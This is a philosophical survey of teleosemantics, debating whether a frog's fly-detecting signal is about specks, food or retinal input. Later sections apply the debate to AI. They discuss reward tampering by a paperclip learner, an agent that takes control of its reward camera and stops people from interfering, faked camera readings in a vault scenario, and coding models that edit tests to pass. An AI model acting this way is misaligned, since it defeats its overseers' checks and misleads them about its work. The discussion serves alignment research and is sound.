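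Carolyn Price (2001) defends Millikan's description of the kimu by arguing that content should make an animal's behaviour reasonable. She thinks that wanting to avoid snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than wanting to see something red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that wanting to watch a sunrise is reason enough. The flag is also harder for her to explain, because walking into a crowd of snorf makes no sense for a creature that wants to avoid them. Price has to suppose that the kimu cannot represent snorf correctly when something red is nearby.

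### What the visual system can respond to

Neander's own theory gives the kimu's state the content that Pietroski wanted. She bases it on what she calls response functions. In her sense, a system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something. A visual system has the function of going into a state R in response to C if selection favoured such systems partly because C caused them to go into R. The content of R is then C.

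The argument for the speck relies on the same point that separated hearts from kidneys, that selection can favour only sensitivities that some ancestors had. The frog's visual system responds to a certain combination of size, darkness and movement, whether or not the thing is nutritious, so selection can't have favoured it for responding to food as such. Selection favoured a response to specks because they were often nutritious, but Neander treats this as a background fact about the frog's evolution, not as part of what R is about. The absence of snorf is likewise a background fact about the kimu.

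This also deals with the growing list of conditions. No ancestral frog could see whether a fly carried an infection, so freedom from infection is never part of the content, however much it mattered to the frogs. The theory doesn't need a special rule to exclude it, or a decision about which explanation of the frog's success is the least detailed. But the pattern of light on the frog's retina is a problem for the theory, because it also causes R and is a still lower candidate for the content.

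Neander offers this as a theory of sensory and perceptual states, so she isn't committed to saying that people can only think about what they can see. But she hopes it will serve as a foundation for a theory of more sophisticated contents, and Martínez complains that she hasn't shown how to extend it. Very low-level contents that seem acceptable for a frog would be hard to accept for human beliefs.

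### Whether enough room for error remains

The frog can be wrong even if R is about the dark speck. Some early writers on teleosemantics assumed otherwise, and so concluded that R had to be about flies or food. On Neander's theory, the frogs with brain damage are wrong, and R would also be false if something large and looming, or an experimenter's electrode, set it off. In the invented example, the speck reading leaves two errors in every hundred signals, which is enough to meet the requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent.

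Philosophers still disagree about whether a healthy frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet. Neander thinks it doesn't. The frog's visual system is doing what it evolved to do, and she finds it strange to call the result an error when nothing has malfunctioned. People often make mistakes when nothing is wrong with them, but she attributes these mistakes to learning and inference, since good reasoning can lead to a false conclusion. The frog's response to specks is presumably innate and involves no inference.

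This argument is weaker than it looks, because a biological item can fail to do what selection favoured it for without being defective. Most healthy sperm cells never fertilise an egg, because success also depends on their surroundings. Millikan can say the same about the frog's signal when the nearest speck is a pellet. Neander's own theory also seems to allow such errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions colour contrast illusions as cases where a state about red could occur without anything red being present, and people with healthy eyes have these illusions. If a healthy visual system can be wrong about red, the frog's health doesn't show that it is right about the pellet.

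### What neuroscientists attribute to the animal

So far both sides have relied heavily on intuitions about what counts as a mistake. Peter Schulte, in *How Frogs See the World* (2012), regards such intuitions as a dubious guide and proposes an empirical test, which is whether the contents a theory assigns fit our best scientific explanations of what the animal does. He argues that Millikan's theory fails this test for the frog, because it leaves out properties that should be in the content (small, dark and moving) and includes one that shouldn't be (being frog food). One reason is that, in standard theories of vision, the brain represents the visible surfaces of things before it represents anything hidden. If R is only about food, the frog skips the earlier stage.

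*Seeing Past Causes* (Collier, 2018) describes a fairly well understood circuit in toads. When a worm crawls past a toad, T5.2 cells in the toad's tectum fire and trigger an attack. One group of cells excites the T5.2 cells and another inhibits them, and both groups get their input from the retina. The balance between the two makes the T5.2 cells respond to things with the shape and movement of a worm. They also respond to *Eisenia foetida*, a red earthworm that tastes bad and that Collier doesn't count as toad prey. Neander argues for low content on the grounds that we have to mention this worm's shape to explain why the circuit fires at it too, and that calling the circuit a prey detector would not explain this.

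Price's principle about reasonable behaviour gives the opposite result. Lunging at something is appropriate for a toad only if the thing is prey, so an explanation that makes the lunge appropriate will credit the toad with a state about prey. Collier connects the disagreement with the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between levels of explanation. One level describes the steps by which a system gets from input to output. Another describes what those steps are for, which requires looking at the animal's surroundings. T5.2 responds to worm-like things because such things are prey often enough.

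Schulte's test therefore favours low content only if the aim is to explain visual processing. Jörg-Peter Ewert, who did much of the work on toads, refers to both worm-like features and prey. According to Collier, Ewert holds that the toad represents worm-like features explicitly and prey implicitly, in combinations of those features. Collier infers that the state has both contents and that each serves a different kind of explanation.

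But a scientist who calls something a prey detector may only be describing its function. A physiologist can say that a reflex serves to protect the eye without supposing that anything in the reflex is about danger. If "prey" appears only in the answer to why toads have this circuit, then Millikan and Neander can both accept the answer, and it supports neither of their views on content. To support high content, the explanation would have to require a state about prey inside the toad. Collier recognises that appropriate behaviour isn't enough to establish such a state. If prey were always everywhere and toads flicked out their tongues at random, every flick would be appropriate, but we wouldn't say the toads had any state about prey.

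### Answers between the two ends

Nicholas Agar suggested in 1993 that R is about small, dark, moving food. This includes every property of the fly that contributed to selection, so there is no need to choose between them. For a healthy frog, which snaps only at small, dark, moving things, Agar's answer matches Millikan's in practice. The two differ only in unusual cases, such as a frog with brain damage that lunges at something large but edible.

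Artiga objects that combining the candidates avoids indeterminacy but creates another problem. If we include everything that was causally relevant, the dragonfly's neurons will be about a small, black, nutritious, non-poisoned, fitness-enhancing mosquito, and no scientist attributes a content like that. A definite answer is worth little on its own. As Neander once remarked, a theory on which every mental state means that today is Tuesday would also avoid indeterminacy. Agar could shorten his list by leaving out poison and fitness, but then he would need a rule for what to leave out, which is what Millikan was looking for.

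Price tries to determine a trait's function before turning to content. She denies that traits have several functions of the kind that Neander described, and proposes a set of principles for identifying each trait's one correct function. Berent Enç agreed in 2002 that teleosemantics needs functions to be this definite, but he argued that her principles don't make them definite enough.

In his thesis, *A Naturalistic Account of Content and an Application to Modal Epistemology*, which preceded his paper on indeterminacy, Martínez (2010) traces the problem to theories that start with only what is useful or only what is detectable. Theories that start with what is useful give a signal contents like "a mate that is fertile and won't die before reproducing", while theories that start with what is detectable give it contents too close to the sense organs. He proposes building content from both.

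The proposal relies on the philosopher Richard Boyd's view of natural kinds. On this view, a kind such as an animal species is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some process keeps them together. Democritus could benefit from grabbing orange round things only because many of them were nutritious. Martínez takes such a pair of properties, one detectable and one useful, and looks for the process that has kept them together. In Democritus's surroundings, that process is the reproduction of peach trees. Martínez then adds every other property that the same process keeps together with the original pair, such as having a peach's DNA. The resulting cluster is the kind *peach*, and the content of Democritus's state is that there is a peach nearby. If someone shows him a cardboard orange, he mistakenly represents it as a peach.

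It shouldn't matter which pair we start with, because "orange and nutritious" and "round and free of poison" lead to the same process and so to the same cluster. But a process that is too broad would include too much in the content. If the whole earth were one self-regulating system, it would keep peaches together with an iron core far below them, and the core would become part of the content. Martínez therefore chooses the most specialised process, the one whose cluster is contained in the cluster of every other process that keeps the original pair together.

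Artiga regards this answer and Millikan's as the two most promising, though he thinks neither fully succeeds. He combines parts of both in what he calls explanation-based teleosemantics. Millikan's theory can exclude the light on the retina, he argues, because an explanation of how the dragonfly's motor system caught its prey needs to mention only the prey. It can't determine which of the prey's properties the signal is about, but Martínez's clusters help with that.

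For the frog, the method implies that the signal is about flies if flies are the only food that matters, because the reproduction of flies then explains why small dark moving things near the pond are so often good to eat. This answer falls between the speck and food. But real frogs also eat worms and other insects, and no single species' reproduction explains why all of these both look edible and are edible. Martínez admits that in some cases there may be no most specialised process, and that the method would then need refining. A frog with a varied diet may well be one of these cases.

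## Why is a signal about the object and not about the sensory input?

Millikan and Neander disagree about what the frog's signal, R, is about, but both think it is about an object in the frog's surroundings. The light from a fly and the pattern it makes on the frog's retina also cause R, and the distality problem is to explain why R isn't about them.

Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* distinguishes the distality problem from the choice between speck and food. People who argue about speck and food agree on which object the signal is about, but disagree about which property it attributes to that object. The distality problem is to determine which object the signal is about. Suppose an experimenter projects the image of a small moving speck straight onto a frog's retina, with nothing in front of the frog. The frog has made a mistake if R is about specks or food, but not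 if R is about the retina.

The problem arises for perception in general, even if we could perhaps accept that frogs represent only their own retinas. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who sees a chair across the room may walk over and sit on it, which would be strange if seeing represented only a pattern of firing in the eye.

Neander's theory is especially vulnerable to this problem because it derives content from what causes the signal. She uses a test to decide which property of an event caused it. The toad's T5.2 cells fire at a piece of cardboard that has the shape and movement of a worm but isn't food, and they don't fire at food that lacks that shape and movement. So they respond to the shape and movement. But the cells would also fire if the pattern a worm-like object makes on the retina occurred without the object, and they wouldn't fire at the object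 if it left no pattern. Neander's test compares two properties of one event, so strictly it doesn't apply to an object and its retinal pattern. Still, the reasoning that favors the worm-like object over food as the signal's content seems to favor the retinal pattern over the object.

Millikan's account handles this problem more easily. Retinal images and reflected light don't feed frogs, so on her account the signal's content is distal. The solutions below matter most to people who think content depends at least partly on what the signal responds to.

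### Magnets that lead down into the mud

Fred Dretske raised the problem in 1986 with the example of ocean bacteria that live without oxygen. Some of these bacteria contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that pull them towards magnetic north. In their habitat, this also takes them down into sediment with little oxygen. If you hold a bar magnet nearby, you can lead them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them.

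On Dretske's account, a representation is about what it has the function of indicating. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as nothing else in the neighbourhood rings doorbells. Dretske imagines people making doorbells out of nuts, so that squirrels ring them too and a ring no longer indicates that a person is there. In the bacteria's normal surroundings, the alignment of their magnets indicates where the oxygen-poor sediment is, but only by indicating the direction of the local magnetic field.

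Selection for indicating the local field was therefore also selection for indicating the sediment. The bar magnet caused an error if the magnets' function is to indicate the sediment, but if their function is to indicate the local field, they did so perfectly and the bacteria were unlucky. The sediment doesn't cause the field the way a fly causes its image on the retina, but on Dretske's account one thing can indicate another without being caused by it. He concluded that a creature with only one way of detecting something gives us no clear case of misrepresentation.

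Suppose the bacteria also had light sensors, and either dim light or the magnetic field could put them into the same inner state. The state can't be about just one of these inputs, because the other also triggers it. It could be about the sediment, which the two inputs have in common. But "north or dim light" also covers every case, and that condition consists entirely of inputs.

The difficulty doesn't depend on the number of sensors. Let *s* be everything that a creature's sensors receive at a given moment, and let *f* be the mechanism that turns this input into an inner state. We can collect all the inputs that lead to R into a set:

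*I*(R) = {*s* : *f*(*s*) = R}

Let *I*(R) be the set of sensory inputs that produce the signal R. If the mechanism works properly, R occurs only when the input is in this set, and always when it is, whatever is happening outside. Adding a sensor makes the inputs in the set more complicated, but the set still exists. No external object can correlate with R better than membership in *I*(R) does, so correlation alone is never a reason to choose the object over the input. A theory on which R is about the object needs some other reason to rule out *I*(R).

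### New routes to the same snake

One reason, from Dretske, is that an animal can learn new signs of the same object. Garson's example is a kangaroo rat that can detect rattlesnakes by sight and by sound, and can learn other signs of them, such as a smell. Each time the rat learns a sign, its mechanism *f* changes and so does the set of inputs that trigger R, so no fixed list of inputs can be the content of R throughout the rat's life. The inputs are still signs of a snake after each change.

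Barry Loewer objected in 1987 that learning ends at death. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, his point is that a dead creature can't acquire more routes, so there is a complete, though possibly long, list of the inputs that its state came to indicate. Loewer suggested that Dretske might appeal to routes the creature could have acquired, but wasn't sure this would work. One reason for doubt is that a laboratory could train a rat to react to almost anything, including a tone that has nothing to do with snakes. To leave out the tone, we would have to count only possible routes *to snakes*, which assumes the content we were trying to explain.

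Garson thinks Dretske stated his solution badly. Dretske wrote as if R had both a changing content (the current list) and an unchanging one (the snake), and we had to choose the snake. On Garson's version, the list is not R's content at any moment, because content depends on function and no mechanism in the species has the function of producing R in response to that list. The mechanism's function is to produce R in response to whatever inputs the rat's learning recruits.

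Garson's version answers Loewer, but it allows a different proximal candidate. The signal could be about "an input that the rat's learning has recruited", a description of inputs that stays the same throughout the rat's life. To conclude that the signal is about the snake instead, we still have to say that learning recruited those inputs *because* they were signs of snakes.

Dretske's solution also excludes too much. If only creatures that can learn new routes have states with definite contents, then innate perceptual systems such as the frog's have none. In 1988 Dretske seems to have dropped the learning requirement as a general condition on content, keeping it only for content that explains behaviour. That leaves the innate cases without a solution.

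### Means and ends

Neander's solution doesn't require learning. She accepts that selection favoured the frog's visual system for responding both to specks and to retinal patterns, and points out that it favoured one response for the sake of the other. Her condition has two parts. A perceptual state R has the content "C is present", and not the content that some nearer cause is present, if:

1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C; and
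2. if selection also favoured the system for producing R in response to the nearer cause, it did so because this was a means of producing R in response to C, and not the other way round.

The frog responded to certain patterns on its retina as a means of responding to specks, not the other way around. This gives a reason to disregard *I*(R), since the inputs in that set matter only because of what they are signs of.

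But if we follow means to ends, we need to know where to stop. Neander stops before food because the frog's visual system isn't sensitive to nutritional value, so food fails the first part of her condition. Peter Schulte devised a case in which this doesn't help. Some insects turn red whenever they eat potassium, and toads, which need potassium, snap at them only when they are red. The potassium causes the redness and the redness causes the signal, so the toad responds to potassium by means of responding to red. Neander's condition therefore seems to make the signal about potassium, the kind of hidden property she wanted to keep out of perception.

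She can't easily reply that the toad responds to potassium only by way of the colour, because it also responds to the colour only by way of the light. Garson concludes that she must either change the condition or accept hidden contents. Accepting them would be a smaller problem than it sounds, since potassium is at least in the insect and not in the toad's eye, but it would weaken her case against Millikan.

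### The same worm at different distances

Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, keeps Neander's general approach but replaces her solution. He relies on perceptual constancy, the ability to track a stable feature of an object while the sensory input varies. For example, a tennis ball coming towards you seems to stay the same size, though its image on your retina grows. A sheet of paper looks white both in daylight and in a dim room.

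Toads have size constancy too. In *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Balthazar quotes Schulte's example of an elongated object one centimetre high, which excites the toad's T5.2 cells whether its image is 2 or 32 degrees high. (These angles put the object about 29 centimetres away in the first case and less than 2 in the second.) No single retinal pattern is present every time the cells fire normally, but an object of the right kind is. Schulte infers that the visual system has the function of responding to the object.

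He adds two conditions. *I*(R) is also present every time, so he first requires the content to be the most natural of the signal's normal causes, meaning the least disjunctive. This favours "an object one centimetre high" over a long list of retinal patterns. Second, where several causes are equally natural, he chooses the most immediate, so the toad's signal is about the red speck and not about potassium. He applies the naturalness condition first because the most immediate cause of all would be something inside the toad.

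Garson objects to each part of Schulte's account. Dretske had already proposed that many inputs map onto one state, and constancy is only one way for this to happen. Dretske's proposal also covers a snake that the rat can see, hear or smell. Garson complains that Schulte uses Dretske's argument to support a narrower claim without defending the restriction. Schulte could reply that he only set out to explain perception, and Garson admits that the disagreement may then depend on how much one values a general theory.

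Garson argues that the naturalness requirement gives the right answer, but only because Schulte stipulates it. That may be a little harsh, since people usually prefer to explain an event by a cause they can state without a long list of alternatives, whether or not content is involved. But if "natural" only means "easy for us to describe", the content of the frog's signal will depend on our minds, which teleosemantics was supposed to avoid. Garson also thinks the immediacy requirement addresses the wrong problem. Once we agree that the signal is about the insect, choosing between its colour and its potassium is another version of the choice between speck and food.

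Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replies that these criticisms miss their target and that Garson's Dretskean alternative isn't viable.

Balthazar raises a different difficulty, about the history of selection. Suppose a species' visual system is capable of constancy, but its ancestors always lived in the same light and saw a certain colour in the same way, so that the colour came with one kind of input whenever it mattered to selection. The system could have recognised the colour from other inputs but never had to, so the input and the colour are equally good candidates for what it was selected to respond to. Constancy helps to decide between them only if the inputs varied during selection. Balthazar considers this a minor complaint that Schulte could probably accommodate.

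His main objection starts from the fact that the light reaching the eye is the product of the illumination, the proportion the surface reflects, and the proportion the air lets through. In an invented example with clear air, white paper that reflects 80 per cent of 100 units of light sends 80 units to the eye, and so does a grey card that reflects 20 per cent of 400 units. The visual system can't work out from that number alone how much light the surface reflects. Balthazar argues that if we look at how vision deals with this, we find proximal stimulation that is present in all the normal cases after all.

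Variation rules out the crudest proximal candidates, but whatever the system uses to cope with the variation may be a proximal candidate too. If a piece of paper lies on a table that reflects half as much light as it does, the ratio between the light from the two is 2 to 1 in any lighting. A system could achieve constancy by responding to this ratio, which is a property of the input and isn't a long disjunction. Neander's distinction between means and ends still applies, because the ratio is useful only as a sign of the paper's colour. So the most plausible solution probably needs her asymmetry even where constancy has ruled out some proximal candidates.

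### A learner rewarded for pictures of paperclips

Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, connects the frog to a problem with artificial agents. He imagines a reinforcement learner that gets a reward when its camera shows huge piles of paperclips. A clever learner could tape a high-resolution picture of paperclips in front of the camera. One that understood its own design could bypass the camera and feed in the digitised image directly. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments that ran electric current into the reward centres of animals' brains.

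A learner's goal might be to make paperclips or to receive images of them. Petersen compares this to the question of whether a frog is thinking about flies or about a spot on its retina. He answers that the more ways the frog has of sensing flies, the fewer candidates there are for what it is thinking about. If the frog also needed a signal from infrared sensors before it would snap, "dark moving spot" would no longer explain its behaviour, and we would have to say at least "dark, warm, moving spot". He adds in a note that this may constrain only what we can reasonably attribute to the frog, not the content of its thought.

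Petersen proposes giving the learner several separate rewards. It might be rewarded for images of paperclips, the feel of wire passing through its intake, and the tinkling of clips as they land on the pile. Together these rewards might triangulate the paperclips, much as people evolved to reproduce through separate rewards for eating, sex and looking after children. Petersen is aware that people often get those rewards without reproducing.

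The rewards must not be freely exchangeable, or they will amount to one reward with an either-or condition. Some invented figures show why:

| What the machine does | Images | Sound | Feel of wire | Sum | Lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes paperclips | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Tapes a picture to its camera | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Fakes all three inputs | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 20 |

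The picture beats making paperclips if the designers add the three rewards together, but not if they use the lowest of the three. Petersen suggests more complicated constraints of this kind, and hopes that a learner trying to satisfy them all might come to treat paperclips as what underlies them. But faking all three inputs wins under either rule. He also acknowledges what he calls the recipe problem. Nobody knows which mixture of simple rewards would produce the intended goal, and with a very powerful system there may be no second attempt.

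The arguments for distal content in perception are also hard to apply to reward, because they rely on one object producing many different inputs, whereas with reward many different situations lead to one number. Even Petersen's separate rewards have to be combined into a single number before the learner can choose between policies. So although Schulte used the requirement that the cause be present every time against the retina, it doesn't count against the reward signal, which was present whenever the learner's behaviour was strengthened.

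Millikan's answer to the distality problem also favours the reward signal over the object when applied to a reinforcement learner. On her account, the frog's signal isn't about the retinal image because retinal images never fed a frog. But training keeps whatever increases the learner's reward signal, and paperclips matter to training only as a means to reward. This doesn't show that the learner's goal is reward, since a desire for food, in Papineau's example, isn't about every effect that selection favoured it for. It does mean that we can't simply apply a solution for the frog's perception to the learner's goal.

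Petersen doubts that having the agent score states of the world instead of its inputs is enough to avoid the problem. Such an agent would score a world with real paperclips higher than a world with pictures of them. But it can't track the world in every detail, so it must learn which features to attend to, and it may learn a way of describing the world that makes its goals look closer to fulfilment than they are.

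### Two models of what reward depends on

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made the problem more precise in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number representing how well things are going in the world. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The reward is the number on the box in the distal model, and the number the camera sees in the proximal model.

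As long as nothing comes between the camera and the box, the two models predict the same reward at every step, so no amount of past data can show which is right. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a high number on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the number on the paper is 1, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1, so the agent has little to lose by trying. It will find that the proximal model is right, which gives it a reason to take control of the camera and stop people from interfering.

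That conclusion needs several assumptions. The agent must be able to think of both models, and it must plan rationally, including about when an experiment is worth running. It must expect to lose little by experimenting, whichever model is true. It must not have a strong inductive bias towards the distal model (a prior tendency to prefer it when both fit the data). The outcome would be as catastrophic as Cohen and his colleagues fear only if it is possible to secure reward in this way and the agent can defeat the people who try to prevent it.

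The assumption about bias is the closest to the philosophical dispute. A learner with Schulte's preference for natural causes would be biased towards objects, but here "the number the camera sees" is no more disjunctive than "the number on the box". The argument also concerns an agent that models its reward and plans to maximise it, and a policy trained with rewards won't necessarily do either.

### Whether more sensors help

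In their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People rate its plans by looking at a camera's picture of the vault. A plan that keeps the diamond safe gets a good rating, but so does one in which a thief takes the diamond and puts something in front of the camera to make it look as if the diamond is still there.

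Adding more cameras, or a scale under the diamond, doesn't settle what the AI's goal is about. "All the instruments give good readings" still fits every rating that people have given, just as *I*(R) fits every occurrence of R. Training separates the diamond from the readings only if it includes cases where the readings are good, the diamond is gone, and the rating is bad, and for those cases someone has to find out by other means that the diamond is gone. More sensors are still useful in practice, because a plan then has to fake every reading at once, and at some point it is easier to keep the diamond.

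The report therefore considers training the AI to answer questions about the diamond, because it may know more than the camera shows. This runs into the same problem, since an AI that reports what it knows and an AI that predicts what a human would conclude from the evidence will give the same answers wherever the humans are right. People can supply reliable training data only for those cases.

Researchers can separate a task from the check on it by testing language models that write code. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini altered programming problems so that the automated tests contradicted the written instructions. A model could pass only by violating the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed roughly three-quarters of the problems in one set. Models' methods included editing the tests and writing code that recognised particular test cases. Stricter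 prompts reduced this behaviour considerably.

The result is good evidence that these models often satisfy the tests in ways that go against the stated task. It is weaker evidence about their goals, because a model may take passing the tests to be what the user really wants, and the effect of the prompts suggests that this sometimes happens. It also doesn't show that the models pursue reward, because the experiment didn't separate the tests, which are files the model can read and edit, from the reward, which was a number its training process used.

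## Is there a fact of the matter when history fits several contents?

Millikan and Neander both assume that the frog's signal has one correct content, and that philosophers only need the right principle to identify it. Philosophers have proposed principles for decades without agreeing on one. One response is to accept that the signal has no single content. Another is to look at how an animal would learn from its mistakes, rather than at what selection favoured in the past.

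### No fact beyond the best interpretation

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett denied that evolution gives states more precise meanings than the best interpretation can find in them. One of his examples is a vending machine that enters a state, Q, when someone inserts an American quarter or anything else with the same relevant physical properties. In the United States, it is an error if a metal slug puts the machine into Q. If the owner ships the machine to Panama to accept quarter-balboas, which also put it into Q, then Q is about quarter-balboas. An American quarter now causes an error, though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks there is no deeper fact about what Q means, because its meaning depends on the job people give the machine.

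Dennett thinks we find functions in nature by asking what an organism would be for if someone had designed it well. On this view, if two answers make equally good sense of an organ, there is no further fact about its function or the content of its signals. This is a response to the objection that the machine gets its purpose from people and the frog from natural selection.

The claim that there is no fact of the matter seems too strong for hearts, where the causal facts favour pumping over thumping. It is more plausible for the frog, where the causal facts favour neither the look of the fly nor its food value.

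Dennett also thinks that richer perception and behaviour leave fewer candidates for what a state is about. We might say that a simple thermostat "believes" the room is too cold, but the same device could control the water level in a tank if we connected it to a float and a valve. If it could also see people shivering, hear their complaints and order fuel for the boiler, each addition would rule out more interpretations, until the only sensible one was about heating a room. By this standard, the frog's signal is open to more interpretations than a person's belief about a fly.

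### A signal with several contents

In 2021, Bergman defended what he calls indeterminacy realism. On this view, the frog's signal R really does have several contents, so a theory that assigns it several describes it correctly. He contrasts this with Donald Davidson's view that different interpretations of a speaker can be equally correct and complete, much as we can give a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. For Bergman, "there is a speck at *x*" and "there is food at *x*" each describe only part of R's content, and a complete description must include both.

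He first has to show that a state with several contents could still represent anything. A puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke illustrates the worst kind of indeterminacy. In it, someone has never added a number larger than 57. Kripke asks what makes it true that she means addition by "plus", so that 68 plus 57 is 125, and not a deviant rule on which the answer is 5. Her past use fits both rules, along with endlessly many others. If R's content were indeterminate in this way, R could mean anything.

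The word "bald" is indeterminate in a milder way. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but it is still wrong to call a man with a full head of hair bald, and we communicate well with the word. Bergman argues that R is more like "bald". Its contents have to help explain how ancestral frogs got fed, so they can only fall within a limited range from speck to food. He imagines a talking frog that hears a sentence indeterminate between "there is a fly over there" and "there is a small dark moving thing over there", and argues that the frog could still decide what to do.

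Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, gives up vagueness as support for his view. R has a definite list of contents, because on his account each content either meets the theory's condition or doesn't. A list for "tall" would include contents such as "at least 179.9 cm", "at least 180.0 cm" and "at least 180.1 cm", but there seems to be no sharp line between the heights that belong on it and those that don't. Bergman can still use the contrast with Kripke's puzzle, which is all he needs to show that indeterminacy doesn't always rule out meaning.

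However, keeping the list short requires an extra assumption. Every meal that an ancestral frog caught also fits the pattern "an insect before a certain date, or a pellet after that date followed by food from a kindly researcher". Bergman excludes such patterns by counting only natural resemblances to past successes, and points out that many other philosophical problems need the same distinction. This is reasonable, but like Schulte's appeal to natural causes, it raises the worry that the limits of R's content might depend on us.

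### What the disagreement shows

Bergman's positive argument, which develops a suggestion by Papineau, starts from disagreement among the experts. People with rival theories can usually test them against cases where they agree on the answer. In this debate they disagree about the cases too. Millikan thinks a correct theory should imply that R is about food, while Neander thinks it should imply that R is about specks.

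More general ideas about what content is for don't resolve this. If it is for making sense of behaviour, "food" is better than "speck", and "food that isn't poisonous" is better still, but if it is for reflecting what an animal can tell apart, "speck" is better. Yet nobody thinks R is about pellets or distant helicopters. Bergman concludes that R has all the contents in the disputed range. Each side has found a norm that applies to R, and they disagree only about which one to call "the content".

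But experts also disagree about matters that have a definite answer. In the late nineteenth century, physicists estimated the earth's age from how fast it had cooled, and geologists estimated it from layers of rock. They disagreed about both the age and the method, but the earth had a definite age, which scientists later measured by radioactive dating. So the lack of an agreed method doesn't show that there is no single answer.

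Bergman could reply that the physicists and geologists at least agreed on what they were trying to find out, while Millikan and Neander might go on disagreeing even if they knew every fact about frogs. This difference is important, but it also weakens his conclusion, because two people who accept all the same facts and apply the word "content" to different ones may simply be using the word differently. If two officials gave different figures for a town's population because only one of them counted the suburbs, we would ask what each was counting. We wouldn't conclude that the town's population was indeterminate. Bergman partly accepts this, since he calls the remaining conflict verbal. His argument is therefore better as a reason to stop looking for *the* content than as evidence of a surprising fact about frogs.

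The argument also assumes that nobody will find a good independent test, but Schulte's appeal to the best scientific explanations might be one. It would support Bergman if explaining the toad's behaviour takes more than one content, as Collier thinks, and count against him if one is enough.

### Whether a pellet is still a mistake

In the 2024 paper, Bergman proposes two tests for any theory that assigns several contents to one state. First, the contents must do what philosophers expect of content, which is to set a standard for error, make sense of behaviour and match what the state carries information about. Second, the theory must account for the contents that people attribute to states.

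Error is the hardest part of the first test. If R has both contents, then a frog that snaps at a pellet is right about the speck and wrong about the food. Bergman accepts this, and says that a signal can be correct in some respects and to some degree. In the invented example of 100 signals, the results would be:

| Signals | As a report of a speck | As a report of food |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | correct | correct |
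| 28 | correct | error |
| 2 | error | error |

Two of the frog's snaps are wrong on both readings, so a theory with several contents still allows for error. But there is no overall verdict on the other 28 snaps, which are the ones Millikan and Neander were arguing about.

If we call a signal simply wrong only when it is wrong on every reading, each content we add can only make simple errors rarer. Bergman leaves open whether the image on the frog's retina counts as another content. If it does, a frog that snaps at a picture projected onto its retina is right on one reading, and R is simply wrong only when something inside the frog sets it off without the usual retinal image. Bergman therefore has a good reason to exclude the retinal image, even though his basic theory allows it as a content.

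Another difficulty is that philosophers usually take a correct representation to be a true one, and most think truth doesn't come in degrees. Bergman can reply that each content is true or false, while the state that has those contents can be more or less correct. But people call sentences true by quoting them, which seems to assume each sentence picks out one content. Bergman admits he would have to explain this practice.

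The rest of the first test is easier to pass. R raises the probability both that a speck is present and that food is present, so listing both contents describes its information more fully than listing one. The frog's snap also makes some sense on either reading, though it makes more sense if R is about food.

The second test raises the question of why people attribute only one content if there are several. Bergman borrows part of an answer from the philosopher Frances Egan, who treats attributions of content as practical tools for researchers. Someone explaining how frogs survive will find it convenient to mention food, while someone explaining how frogs see will mention specks. Unlike Egan, Bergman thinks these attributions describe parts of something real. He discusses only states that report how things are, so whether a goal can have several contents remains open.

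### Why beliefs might be more definite

Most philosophers would reject a theory that made ordinary human beliefs as indeterminate as the frog's signal. Bergman thinks he can avoid this, because beliefs take part in inference and the frog's signal mostly doesn't.

People can come to believe a fly is present by seeing it, hearing it or being told about it. Like the kangaroo rat with its snakes, we can also learn new signs, so our belief isn't tied to a fixed list of appearances. Bergman illustrates this with an imaginary frog that learns not to snap after hearing the pop of a BB gun, because it has found pellets hard and unpleasant to swallow. If R were about specks, this frog would be learning to ignore specks that were there. It seems odd to call that a failure when the frog has become better at feeding itself. Bergman concludes that R was about flies, or edible things, all along.

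Beliefs also have many uses. Someone who believes that there is a fly in the kitchen might cover the food, open a window or fetch a hungry pet frog. Whether the fly is edible matters only for feeding the frog, so edibility isn't a condition for success in general. But all these uses require that there is a fly in the kitchen. The variety of evidence thus excludes contents that are too low, and the variety of uses excludes contents that are too specific.

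Bergman calls the argument "somewhat impressionistic", and it has gaps. Schulte suggested to him that when the frog learns about the pop, the content of R may change from one set of triggers to another. In that case, learning wouldn't show what R was about beforehand. The argument from many uses also seems to count conditions that follow from the intended one as contents. For example, whenever there is a fly in the kitchen there is also an insect there, so under Bergman's basic rule the belief could have both contents.

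Martínez raises a problem about beliefs that never helped anyone, such as the belief that there was food in the Pinatubo volcano during an eruption. Nobody could have acted successfully on this belief, so past successes fit more than one rule for what it means, yet it still seems to have a definite content. Bergman acknowledges that he overlooked such cases in 2021. He is optimistic that teleosemantics can handle them, but leaves the defence for another occasion.

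In *The Persistence of Indeterminacy*, a 2024/25 University of Milan doctoral thesis, Papic replies only briefly to Bergman, saying that teleosemantics still doesn't deliver determinate contents, whether or not that is acceptable. Her main objection would apply even if the contents were determinate. She imagines an animal that eats only undamaged apples. It sees an apple with a hole in it and forms the belief that the apple isn't nutritious. Later it sees the same apple from the other side, fails to recognise it, believes it is nutritious and tries to eat it. If both beliefs are just about that apple, the animal has contradicted itself and acted against one of its own beliefs. But it reasoned perfectly well with the information it had. Adapting an argument by Paul Boghossian, Papic concludes that the contents teleosemantics assigns can't explain why such behaviour is rational.

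Teleosemanticists can reply, as they did about angles and sides, that another theory should explain the difference between two ways of thinking about one thing. That reply is harder for Bergman to use, because he expects content to make sense of behaviour, among other things.

### Content from future learning

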